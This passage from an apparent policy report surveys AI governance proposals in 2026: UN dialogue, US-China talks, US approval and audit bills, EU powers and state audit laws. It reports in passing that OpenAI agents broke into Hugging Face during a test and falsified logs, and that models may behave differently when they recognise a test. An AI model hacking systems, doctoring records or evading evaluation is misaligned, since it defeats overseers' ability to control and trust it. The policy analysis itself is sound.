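The fifth step is the weakest. *International Agreements on AI Safety* would give the network of institutes authority to pause development, but its detailed provisions leave enforcement to each government. Secrecy rules may also allow each institute to examine in depth only models from its own country, so the others would have to trust its results. The provisions contain no voting rule or appeal process if, for example, the American institute clears an American model and the Chinese one objects. In 2025, instead of a single official institute, China had five organisations sharing similar functions.

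Setting the standard of proof is just as difficult. UK AISI has said that current evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. If the institutes insist on strong evidence of safety, they will have to pause almost every model above the threshold, making the treaty a ban, but if they accept weaker evidence, they may never order a pause. Scholefield and colleagues recognise that testing is immature and propose starting with measures that need less research, such as security audits and incident reports. They also expect that public support for a treaty may come only after AI has caused concrete harm. The incidents of 2026 have so far led governments to talk more but have not brought a treaty much closer.

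### The UN Global Dialogue

The resolution that created the UN panel also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Dialogue is meant to facilitate discussion and meets once a year for at most two days, according to Digital Watch's *Launch of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The first session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide* calls it the first international AI forum to include all 193 UN member states alongside companies, researchers and civil society.

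The organisers had received more than 1,500 written submissions. IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026) reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building (the skills and infrastructure to develop and use AI) first, while most other groups put safety first. This is a bad sign for an inspectorate, since only governments can create one.

The co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary on 8 September. They saw four areas of emerging agreement, including the promise of AI for development and the persistent gaps between countries in computing power, data and skills. The co-chairs of the second session, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, have the harder task of seeking common understandings on the priorities for international governance. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for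 AI Governance* (2026) points out that universal membership gives the Dialogue its legitimacy but makes this task difficult. The Dialogue is in force in that it must meet, but it cannot bind a government or a company.

### The US-China dialogue and incident channel

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI risk in Geneva in May 2024. The Chinese delegation dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic and turned the discussion to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The talks did not continue after the US administration changed.

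Trump and Xi revived their governments' talks on AI in May 2026, after the AI company Anthropic alarmed both governments with Mythos, a model with unusual hacking abilities. In late September they agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, and the White House named the wider talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

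The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in all major military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of this in any written statement from the talks. Trump announced "joint guardrails" the next day. He did not say what they would contain or when officials would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Both the channel and the military pledge are at the voluntary stage.

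For a channel between the two governments to work, each must first require its own companies to report serious incidents, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA. The two sides must then agree on which incidents are serious enough to pass on, and employ technical staff to handle them. Without required reporting, a government can warn the other only about incidents it happens to hear of.

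### The case against international authority, and for it

Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI because it would destroy the technology's potential. He has also long argued that regulation would slow American companies and help China win. This argument has some force while nobody can reliably verify what a rival is training, because a treaty would mainly restrain the countries that obeyed it. It is weaker against mutual, verifiable limits. Trump's talk of guardrails with Xi suggests that he objects more to a global regulator than to shared limits in general.

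Beijing is similarly suspicious. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials tend to see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. That view is easy to understand given US chip controls, which Washington tightened again in the week of the Shenzhen summit. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), citing Chinese state media, reports that Xi told Trump the two countries should keep AI under human control, but this is far from agreeing to admit foreign inspectors.

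Supporters of international authority reply that AI accidents and attacks cross borders, and that countries racing each other will neglect safety unless they agree on limits together. Smaller states also complain that it is unfair for countries with advanced AI industries to have written most of the rules while those most exposed to the consequences have had the least say. Rein Tammsaar, Estonia's ambassador to the UN and a co-chair of the first Dialogue, hoped it would bring about AI's "San Francisco moment", referring to the 1945 conference that founded the UN. But he asked for human oversight and safety by design, and did not call for a power to stop a training run.

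Some Chinese scholars favour starting smaller. *China US launch AI dialogue*, from the newsletter aisafetychina, quotes one who calls a sweeping US-China framework "unrealistic" and recommends joint exercises, exchanges on safety testing and incident channels. She warns that one country could mistake the other's malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. Both governments have an interest in preventing that, and neither has to open a laboratory to the other to do so. An incident channel could lead to shared rules for investigating incidents more easily than to inspections or binding limits, since each country would keep its own investigators.

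## Government approval before a model is released

No international body can stop a company from releasing an AI model, but national governments routinely forbid companies to sell medicines or airliners until an official has approved them. Some proposals would apply the same rule to frontier models. Others would let companies release a model without approval, but an official or a judge could stop it if it proved dangerous. In December 2026 the European Union had a law of the second kind, and the United States had no federal AI law of either kind.

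### The steps of approval, and how they work for medicines

An approval law has to settle seven points. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had decades to work them out for medicines.

| Point | A new medicine in the United States | A frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Every new drug | Models or companies above a threshold of compute, cost or revenue |
| Submission | Results of laboratory studies and human trials, manufacturing details, a proposed label | Test results, a safety plan and access to the model |
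| Testing | The manufacturer runs the trials; the FDA checks the data and inspects sites | The developer, private auditors or government staff |
| Standard | "Substantial evidence" that the drug works, and benefits that outweigh its risks | No settled equivalent |
| Decision | The FDA | A government department or a court |
| Time | A target of ten months from the start of formal review, or six for priority drugs | 30 to 60 days in one House bill |
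| Appeal | A hearing at the agency, then a federal court of appeals | A court, which may or may not defer to the agency |

A drug's manufacturer carries the burden of proof, so the FDA refuses the drug if the evidence leaves its safety in doubt. An AI law could likewise require the developer to show that a model is safe enough, or it could require the government to show that the model is dangerous. Current tests seldom settle whether a model is safe enough, so whichever side carries the burden will often lose, and this choice may matter more than any other detail of the law.

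A law requiring approval must also say what happens when officials miss their deadline. Under a 1938 statute, a US drug application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA objected. In 1960 and 1961 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept the sedative thalidomide off the market by repeatedly declaring the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days. Thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in other countries, and in 1962 Congress ended automatic approval.

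The American AI Security Act would introduce something similar for AI. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, proposed the House bill in November 2026. Before releasing a model, developers would give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to it and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before release. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

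Approving an AI model would differ from approving a medicine in several ways. The FDA approves a fixed substance for a stated use, such as lowering blood pressure in adults, whereas a general-purpose model has no stated use and its developer may change it every few weeks. The American AI Security Act would require a new review after each "substantial modification", a term that regulators would have to define. People also try to misuse models, so average results across ordinary users are little evidence of what a determined attacker could do.

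The most important difference between drugs and AI models is when they can do harm. A drug locked in a laboratory harms nobody, so the FDA loses little by concentrating on trials and sales. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face had not yet been released, so a law requiring approval only before public release would not have prevented the break-in.

### From licences to tests: 2023 to 2025

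Licensing, in which an authority must approve a model before its developer trains or releases it, had prominent supporters in 2023. In May, Sam Altman of OpenAI told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability and have the power to withdraw licences. Microsoft proposed something similar that month. In September, Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, who led that subcommittee, published a framework in which an independent body would license developers of sophisticated general-purpose models.

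Opponents said licences would protect the companies asking for them, and Congress did not act. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required some developers to report their safety tests but did not require approval. In May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for American leadership in AI.

Hawley and Blumenthal made another proposal in September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would cover systems trained with more than 10^26 operations and give the Department of Energy 90 days to set up a testing programme. The choice of department makes some sense because its national laboratories look after nuclear weapons and have staff with security clearances. On request, a developer would have to hand over its code, training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Officials would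 attack the model as an adversary might and look for signs that it could escape control or help an enemy build weapons. Anyone who deployed a covered system without taking part would be fined at least $1 million a day.

The bill, which is still only a proposal, sets no standard that a model must meet, so a developer that cooperates fully may deploy its model even if the test results are alarming. The department would have 360 days to recommend a permanent system to Congress, which could include licensing. The testing programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. This makes the bill closer to compulsory research than to drug approval. Studying models before deciding how to regulate them is sensible if the main obstacle is ignorance, but in the meantime it leaves the government without a remedy when the results are alarming.

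### The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act

Two stronger proposals appeared in the first week of December 2026. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December in a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published a discussion draft of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. Both would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations of advanced models, and the government could block a dangerous one. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the two with the revised FRONTIER Act, which would set no binding federal safety standards.

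Of these proposals, the MONITOR Act most resembles drug approval. A developer could not release an advanced model until the regulator had approved it. Government-licensed private auditors, called independent verification organisations, would test the models. Schiff explained his reasons in October at an event covered by MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. He argued that AI companies face a collective action problem because a company that slows down for safety loses ground to rivals that do not, which makes promises hard to keep without a common rule.

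The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies deployed them, even internally. This would address the timing problem that the Hugging Face break-in exposed. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable when their models took unintended actions that harmed third parties.

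CAISI, which now tests models only by agreement, could also require a company to state and keep to limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow, or on what goes into developing them. For example, a company might have to declare that its next model would use no more than three times the computing power of the last. CAISI could require a given level of human oversight as well. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research, in which AI systems develop their successors without people. A limit on computing power would be fairly easy to enforce, but a limit on capabilities would be much harder because developers often cannot predict what a model will be able to do.

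Most of the SAFE AI Act's duties would begin only after 18 months, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once. Some delay is unavoidable because the regulator would have to write standards and hire evaluators, but Hashim and colleagues call the 18-month wait the draft's biggest problem. If a company does one or two frontier training runs a year, it could complete up to three before most of the duties applied.

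In the outline they released on 19 November, the sponsors had promised civil penalties, due process and freedom for states to go further (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*). Jacobs's office says the emergency power is for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Both texts are still proposals. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 lapses, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to start again in the next one.

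Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, has also proposed requiring federal approval before high-risk AI systems are released. The systems would first have to be shown to be safe in isolated government facilities. AI companies would need a public charter, as national banks do, and those worth $1 billion or more would have to get theirs from Congress. Her framework, which she has not introduced as a bill, never defines "AI company" (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies*, 2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

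### Stopping a model without prior approval

The AI Kill Switch Act, proposed by Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would let companies release models without government approval, but they would have to report serious incidents within 15 days and keep the ability to shut down their systems. The Department of Homeland Security could then order a shutdown after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials. Penalties would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

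The bill probably would not have covered the break-in at Hugging Face, although its sponsors presented it as a response to that incident. According to Broadband Breakfast, a covered incident must occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses), and the break-in began during such a test. The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, though Lieu hoped to pass it before the end of the year.

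Anthropic's draft bill, which the company had been circulating privately before Politico published it in October 2026, makes it much harder to stop a model. Developers would test their models, publish safety plans and undergo regular reviews by outside evaluators. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) sets out what would have to follow before anyone could halt the model:

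1. The Commerce Department shows a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people.
2. The risk comes from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.
3. The department asks a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to order a halt.

No other federal agency could suspend the model, and the Commerce Department could not set safety standards for models. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, users and the public. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, cites an objection from Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm of not issuing an order. Calvin thinks the draft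 would make a court order harder to obtain than it is under existing law, partly because it would also stop state courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risks.

There is a serious argument for involving a judge. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi quotes Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, who judged the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act in important ways. But Bullock allowed that someone who takes safety seriously might limit emergency powers if they did not trust the executive branch, since a president could use them against a company he disliked. A court could protect against that without the draft's high threshold of harm or its one-sided list of considerations. For example, a law could let the department halt a model for two weeks and require a judge's approval for anything longer.

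Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the aim was to let the Commerce Department ask a court to block a model with dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards, as quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline of possible legislation that goes well beyond the draft. It includes risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally, and government authority to block unsafe models. Common Dreams also reports a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor. The outline is not a bill, so it is too early to say whether Anthropic would support the MONITOR or SAFE AI Act.

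### What the US government does now

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 directed agencies to design a framework under which developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The order states that the framework does not authorise compulsory licensing, preclearance or permits. The scheme is so far voluntary, like CAISI's testing agreements.

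Ten days after the order, the government showed it could stop a release by other means. Anthropic says US export controls forced it to halt access to two of its models on 12 June. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and access returned the next day, according to The News' *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. Rep. Ted Lieu's office identifies the models as Mythos 5 and Fable 5 and says the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" because of the models' hacking abilities.

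The episode weakens the claim that the United States has no power to stop a model. It also shows the drawbacks of using a power that Congress designed for other purposes. Export rules contain no safety standard for a model, and the law behind them exempts most decisions from ordinary court review. Companies that fear arbitrary treatment might therefore do better under an approval law with published criteria and a right of appeal. Hashim and colleagues say that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. That seems too strong, since the order itself imposes no duty. But after June, a developer has good reason to treat a government request as more than an invitation.

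### The European Union's powers

The EU AI Act lets a company release a general-purpose model without approval. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the EU. The provider must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that a model will reach it. It must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

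These duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can demand documents and test a model itself or through outside experts. A scientific panel that advises the Commission can trigger an inquiry by issuing a formal alert, a power that neither the UN panel nor the International AI Safety Report has. If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the provider to reduce the risk. The Commission can also restrict a model's availability or order its withdrawal from the EU market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU courts.

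The EU approach avoids a backlog of models awaiting approval, but the Commission usually starts its own examination after people have begun using the model. The Act also applies mainly to models on the EU market, so it normally doesn't cover a model that a company keeps for its own use in California.

### One model under each regime

Suppose an American company has $2 billion in yearly revenue, all of it from AI. It has trained a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP and wants to release it on 1 April 2027. Suppose also that each US bill became law on 1 January 2027, and that the American AI Security Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act would all cover a model of this size.

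With chips that sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second and cost $2 an hour, the training takes about 208 million chip-hours and costs about $417 million, well above the Kill Switch Act's $100 million threshold. The company may still fall outside the act, because the act also sets a $500 million threshold for earnings in the previous year, and a new model has earned nothing. That would depend on whether regulators counted the new model as part of a product already on sale.

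| Regime | Who could stop the model | When |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026 order | Nobody under the order; the Commerce Department might use export controls | At any time, if export law applies |
| Risk Evaluation Act | The Energy Department, if the company refuses to take part in testing | From about 1 April 2027, when the programme is due |
| American AI Security Act | The NSA, through its recommendations | Within 60 days of receiving access, once rules exist |
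| MONITOR Act | The new regulator, by withholding approval | Before release, once licensing begins |
| SAFE AI Act | The commerce secretary | By emergency order almost at once; under most other provisions from July 2028 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The Homeland Security Department | After a serious incident, if the revenue test is met |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Before or after release, on proof of a near-term catastrophe |
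| EU AI Act | The European Commission, for the EU market only | Mainly after release |

Suppose tests show that the model would help a novice make a dangerous virus, but nobody knows of a planned attack. The MONITOR regulator could refuse approval. Under the SAFE AI Act, the commerce secretary would have to argue that the danger was immediate enough for an emergency order. Under Anthropic's draft, the department would have to convince a judge that a catastrophe was near. The Energy Department could report the danger, but the company could still release the model the next day.

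If the model instead escapes during an internal test in March, the MONITOR Act's approval rule does not help because the company has not asked to release it. An emergency order under the SAFE AI Act or a judge's order under Anthropic's draft might stop the company from running the model. The Kill Switch Act excludes structured tests.

The penalties also differ in how strongly they would deter the company. It earns about $5.5 million a day, so it could pay the Risk Evaluation Act's minimum of $1 million a day and still profit from a popular model. The maximum EU fine would be $60 million, or about 11 days' revenue. Defying an emergency order under the Kill Switch Act could cost the company $60 million in three days.

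### Objections and replies

**Delay.** Trump expects regulation to hinder American companies and has encouraged "self-policing" instead, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). A wait of 30 to 60 days for one major release would probably not cripple a company. Anthropic says it chose to delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Repeated reviews are a bigger problem. A company that substantially modified its model every two months would spend between half and all of its time under review, and some of those changes would fix security flaws. A regulator could let urgent fixes go ahead and review them afterwards. Schiff's argument about common rules addresses the fear of losing to a domestic rival, but not to a Chinese one.

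Requiring approval can give incumbents an advantage. If compliance costs $20 million a year, that is 1% of revenue for a company with $2 billion in revenue, but 0.1% for one with $20 billion. Sponsors usually reply that high thresholds spare small companies, as the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte does for the FRONTIER Act. High thresholds do spare a start-up with ten employees, but they do little for a challenger just above the threshold, which is the kind of company most likely to compete with the leaders. Free government testing, or fees that rise with revenue, would help that challenger more.

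**Weak state capacity.** CAISI's $10 million a year would not pay for resident evaluators in every frontier company. Congress could charge developers fees, as it does drug manufacturers. The FDA collects more than $4 million for a full drug application, and three such fees would exceed CAISI's present budget. Hiring may be harder than funding, because people who can test a frontier model can earn far more by building one. The MONITOR Act would rely on private testers, but Gottheimer argues that they lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. About 20 advocacy groups, including ARI (2026), asked the Senate in September for both independent audits and standards set by the government. Releases would stall if an understaffed agency had to approve every model, but automatic approval after a deadline, as in the American AI Security Act, would let unexamined models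 through.

Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run. Nobody can recall the copies, and a shutdown order to the developer does not affect those on other people's computers. The EU's power to withdraw a model and the Kill Switch Act are therefore much less effective for these models. This makes a check before release more valuable for open-weight models than for any others. The test would also have to be stricter, because users can retrain a model to remove its safeguards.

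A national approval requirement would do little to control open-weight models from abroad. A US law could stop American cloud companies from hosting an unapproved Chinese model, but it could not easily stop people from downloading one. Gottheimer's China FIREWALL Act is narrower. It would bar Chinese open-weight models from government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them, but companies and private users could still run them.

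## Independent audits and evaluators inside companies

An official deciding whether to block a model depends heavily on what its developer reports. Several proposals would have an outsider check those reports. This idea has gone further in the United States than requiring government approval of models. In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers, starting in 2028.

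### What an auditor checks

An audit examines the company that built a model, while a capability test measures what the model can do. Audits usually start from the company's safety plan, which American bills call a frontier AI framework. For example, a company might promise in its plan to test each new model on questions about making viruses. If a model scored above 60%, the company would add a filter, and a named executive would have to approve the release.

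The capability test produces the score. A compliance audit checks whether the company ran the test before release, recorded the score honestly, added the filter and obtained the approval. An adequacy assessment evaluates whether 60% is a safe threshold and whether the filter would stop a determined user.

Compliance is easier to audit than adequacy because the auditor has a written standard. But compliance audits favour vague plans, since a promise to "consider appropriate safeguards" is almost impossible to break, unlike a promise of a filter at 60%. An adequacy assessment would expose the vague plan, but the assessor would have to decide how much risk is acceptable, and there is no agreed professional standard for that.

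The auditor's access limits what either kind of review can find.

| Access | What the auditor can learn | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Published documents | Whether the plan covers the required subjects | The company may not follow the plan |
| Queries to the model | How the model responds, and whether its safeguards stop common misuse | The model may behave differently when it recognises a test |
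| Model weights | What the model can do once someone removes its safeguards | A thief could steal the weights from a careless auditor |
| Staff and records | Whether tests took place, who approved a release and who objected | Records may be incomplete or false |

A compliance auditor can work mostly from records and interviews and may never need the weights, but an adequacy assessor usually needs access to the model as well. Records alone are also weaker evidence when the systems under review can alter them, as OpenAI's agents did by falsifying logs during the Hugging Face break-in.

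Frequency matters because frontier developers replace their models so quickly. If a company breaks its plan at a random moment, the average wait before an auditor reports it is:

average delay = T / 2 + R

If an auditor needs two months after the audited period ends, a yearly audit reveals a breach an average of eight months after it happens, and a six-monthly audit an average of five. By then the company may have released another model. An evaluator who works inside the company could notice the breach within days.

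### The Great American AI Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published the Great American AI Act as a 269-page discussion draft on 4 June 2026. Its safety title applied to companies that developed the most powerful models and had more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), these companies would have had to hire licensed auditors every six months and give them access to company records, staff and systems. Fines could have reached $1 million per violation per day.

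The auditors were to be independent verification organisations (IVOs) licensed by CAISI. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that they would have both checked compliance and judged whether the company's plan was adequate. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Jay Obernolte's office adds that the draft authorised $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, ten times its present budget, and let it charge fees to auditors and developers.

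Trahan told Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, that she starts with transparency and auditing because lawmakers can take on other policies once they can see into the models. She would accept preemption of state laws only in exchange for the strongest possible federal standard. The draft's preemption would have ended after three years, to force Congress to review the law. Broadband Breakfast reports that the audit requirement would have expired at the same time unless Congress renewed it.

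Two technology trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the draft. Labour and consumer groups attacked the preemption. Ted Lieu and other House Democrats working on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". The White House had been sceptical of any strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

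### The FRONTIER Act

Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the sponsors split the draft by subject because a single bill would have had to go through up to eight House committees. They introduced the safety title as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. The act would make a new under secretary of commerce for AI security, rather than CAISI, responsible for licensing auditors, and would divide developers into three tiers.

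| Tier | Test | Outside review |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | None |
| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and AI development spending of at least $1 billion over 36 months | Yearly compliance audit |
| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and AI development spending of at least $10 billion over 36 months | Yearly compliance audit, and an adequacy assessment at least every six months |

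Every frontier developer would have to publish a report on each new model it deploys and report serious incidents, normally within 72 hours. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, points out that a large developer's compliance auditor would need relevant competence but no licence. Only an independent verification organisation (IVO) could carry out the adequacy assessment.

The tiers spare small companies, but they also leave a gap because they apply only to developers that meet both the revenue test and the spending test. A laboratory that spent $15 billion on a model, kept it for its own research and sold nothing would face no outside review unless an affiliated company had enough revenue. The AI Kill Switch Act's revenue test has a similar flaw.

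#### How an assessment would work

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) gives an IVO access to unredacted materials, records, personnel, systems and anything else "reasonably necessary". The list does not mention model weights, so an IVO might have to argue that it needs them. The company may impose security rules, but the IVO must describe any serious limit on its access in its report. The assessment also covers models the company uses only internally.

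After each assessment:

1. The IVO sends its report to the company and the under secretary at the same time, which makes it harder for the company to negotiate the wording first.
2. Within 14 days the company tells the IVO what it has done, or will do, about the recommendations.
3. Within another seven days the IVO gives a signed opinion on whether those actions are enough.
4. By day 30 the company sends the under secretary a summary of the findings and the opinion. It also publishes a redacted copy of the IVO's report.

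Officials can demand the unredacted report, but the public cannot obtain it under freedom of information law. The under secretary can order an extra assessment at any time, for example to check an IVO's findings or after a serious incident.

If an IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then issue an order suspending or restricting the model. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office, a provisional order lasts 45 days and a final order 90 days, and the secretary can renew a final order only with a fresh finding. The developer can demand a hearing at which the secretary must justify the order, and can then go to court. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day.

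The bill is weaker on less urgent problems. It requires the company to answer the IVO's recommendations, but leaves it to later regulations to specify when the company must take corrective action. A company could reply on time, receive an opinion that its reply was inadequate, and continue as before. It would have to disclose that opinion to the under secretary, and the embarrassment may lead it to reconsider.

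#### The standard of acceptable risk

An IVO has to judge whether a company achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable danger that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

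Read literally, this standard could allow a model that risks causing a disaster, as long as its expected benefits exceed its expected harm. Suppose a model is expected to produce $50 billion in benefits and has a 10% chance of causing a $100 billion disaster. Its expected harm is $10 billion, so it passes. The developer and its customers would receive much of the benefit, but the disaster might harm people who are neither. Regulations could make the test stricter, but the statute does not specify how an IVO should count benefits or whether it should give extra weight to deaths.

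Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects that the bill also leaves the release decision to the developer, which makes this calculation first and has a strong incentive to release. Supporters put more trust in competition among IVOs. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, argues that the technology changes too fast for fixed rules, and that a market of accountable verifiers can keep improving its methods. That is a good reason not to write a single test into law. But the customers in that market are the companies being assessed, and they may prefer lenient methods to better ones.

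#### When the duties would begin, and Trahan's revision

If the bill became law on 1 January 2027, the under secretary would have until 30 June to write the licensing rules. Large developers would have to hire a compliance auditor by 1 January 2028. The adequacy assessments would begin a year after the under secretary first licensed an IVO with the capacity to do them. The bill sets no deadline for that first licence, so an unwilling administration could postpone the assessments, the strictest part of the law, by not licensing any IVOs.

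Unlike the draft, the bill as introduced set no expiry date for its preemption of state laws. Trahan's late-2026 revision would not preempt stricter state laws and would require developers to report more about safety incidents. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that developers would also have to disclose any recursive self-improvement (the use of AI to build its own successors with little human involvement) and submit it to audit. Recursive self-improvement would be hard to audit because much of it happens inside a company, between releases.

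In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December. By early December, Trahan was considering going ahead without him.

### The laws in Illinois and California

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, known as SB 315, into law in early July 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as a significant step beyond the earlier California and New York laws because it requires large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a shift from companies' own reports to verification.

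The Illinois act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but at first it covers little more than disclosure to the state and protection for whistleblowers. The requirements for a safety framework and a yearly audit begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The firm argues that the three states' similar laws already amount to a national standard, since frontier developers operate everywhere. This is probably true of audits too, because a company can hardly audit its safety practices for Illinois alone. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would end this arrangement, whereas Trahan's revision would let Illinois keep any stricter requirements.

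Only the state attorney general can enforce the act. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company with $2 billion in yearly revenue takes in $3 million in about 13 hours, so a critical audit report would probably matter more to it than the fine.

On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on AI auditing, SB 813 by Senator Jerry McNerney and AB 1405 by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. According to CIO Dive, SB 813 sets out how independent verification organisations can assess whether AI systems comply with state law, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence and integrity. An earlier version of SB 813, analysed in a State Assembly committee, also provided for assessments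 against an "advanced safety standard", with a state agency choosing auditors who had shown expertise.

The two states' approaches could complement each other because Illinois has created demand for audits and California is trying to ensure that competent auditors are available. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (October 2026) compares the states' frontier AI laws.

### The White House Accord

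In late September 2026 the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four "layers of controls and audits":

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including whether it hacks other systems.
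2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls operate as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors.

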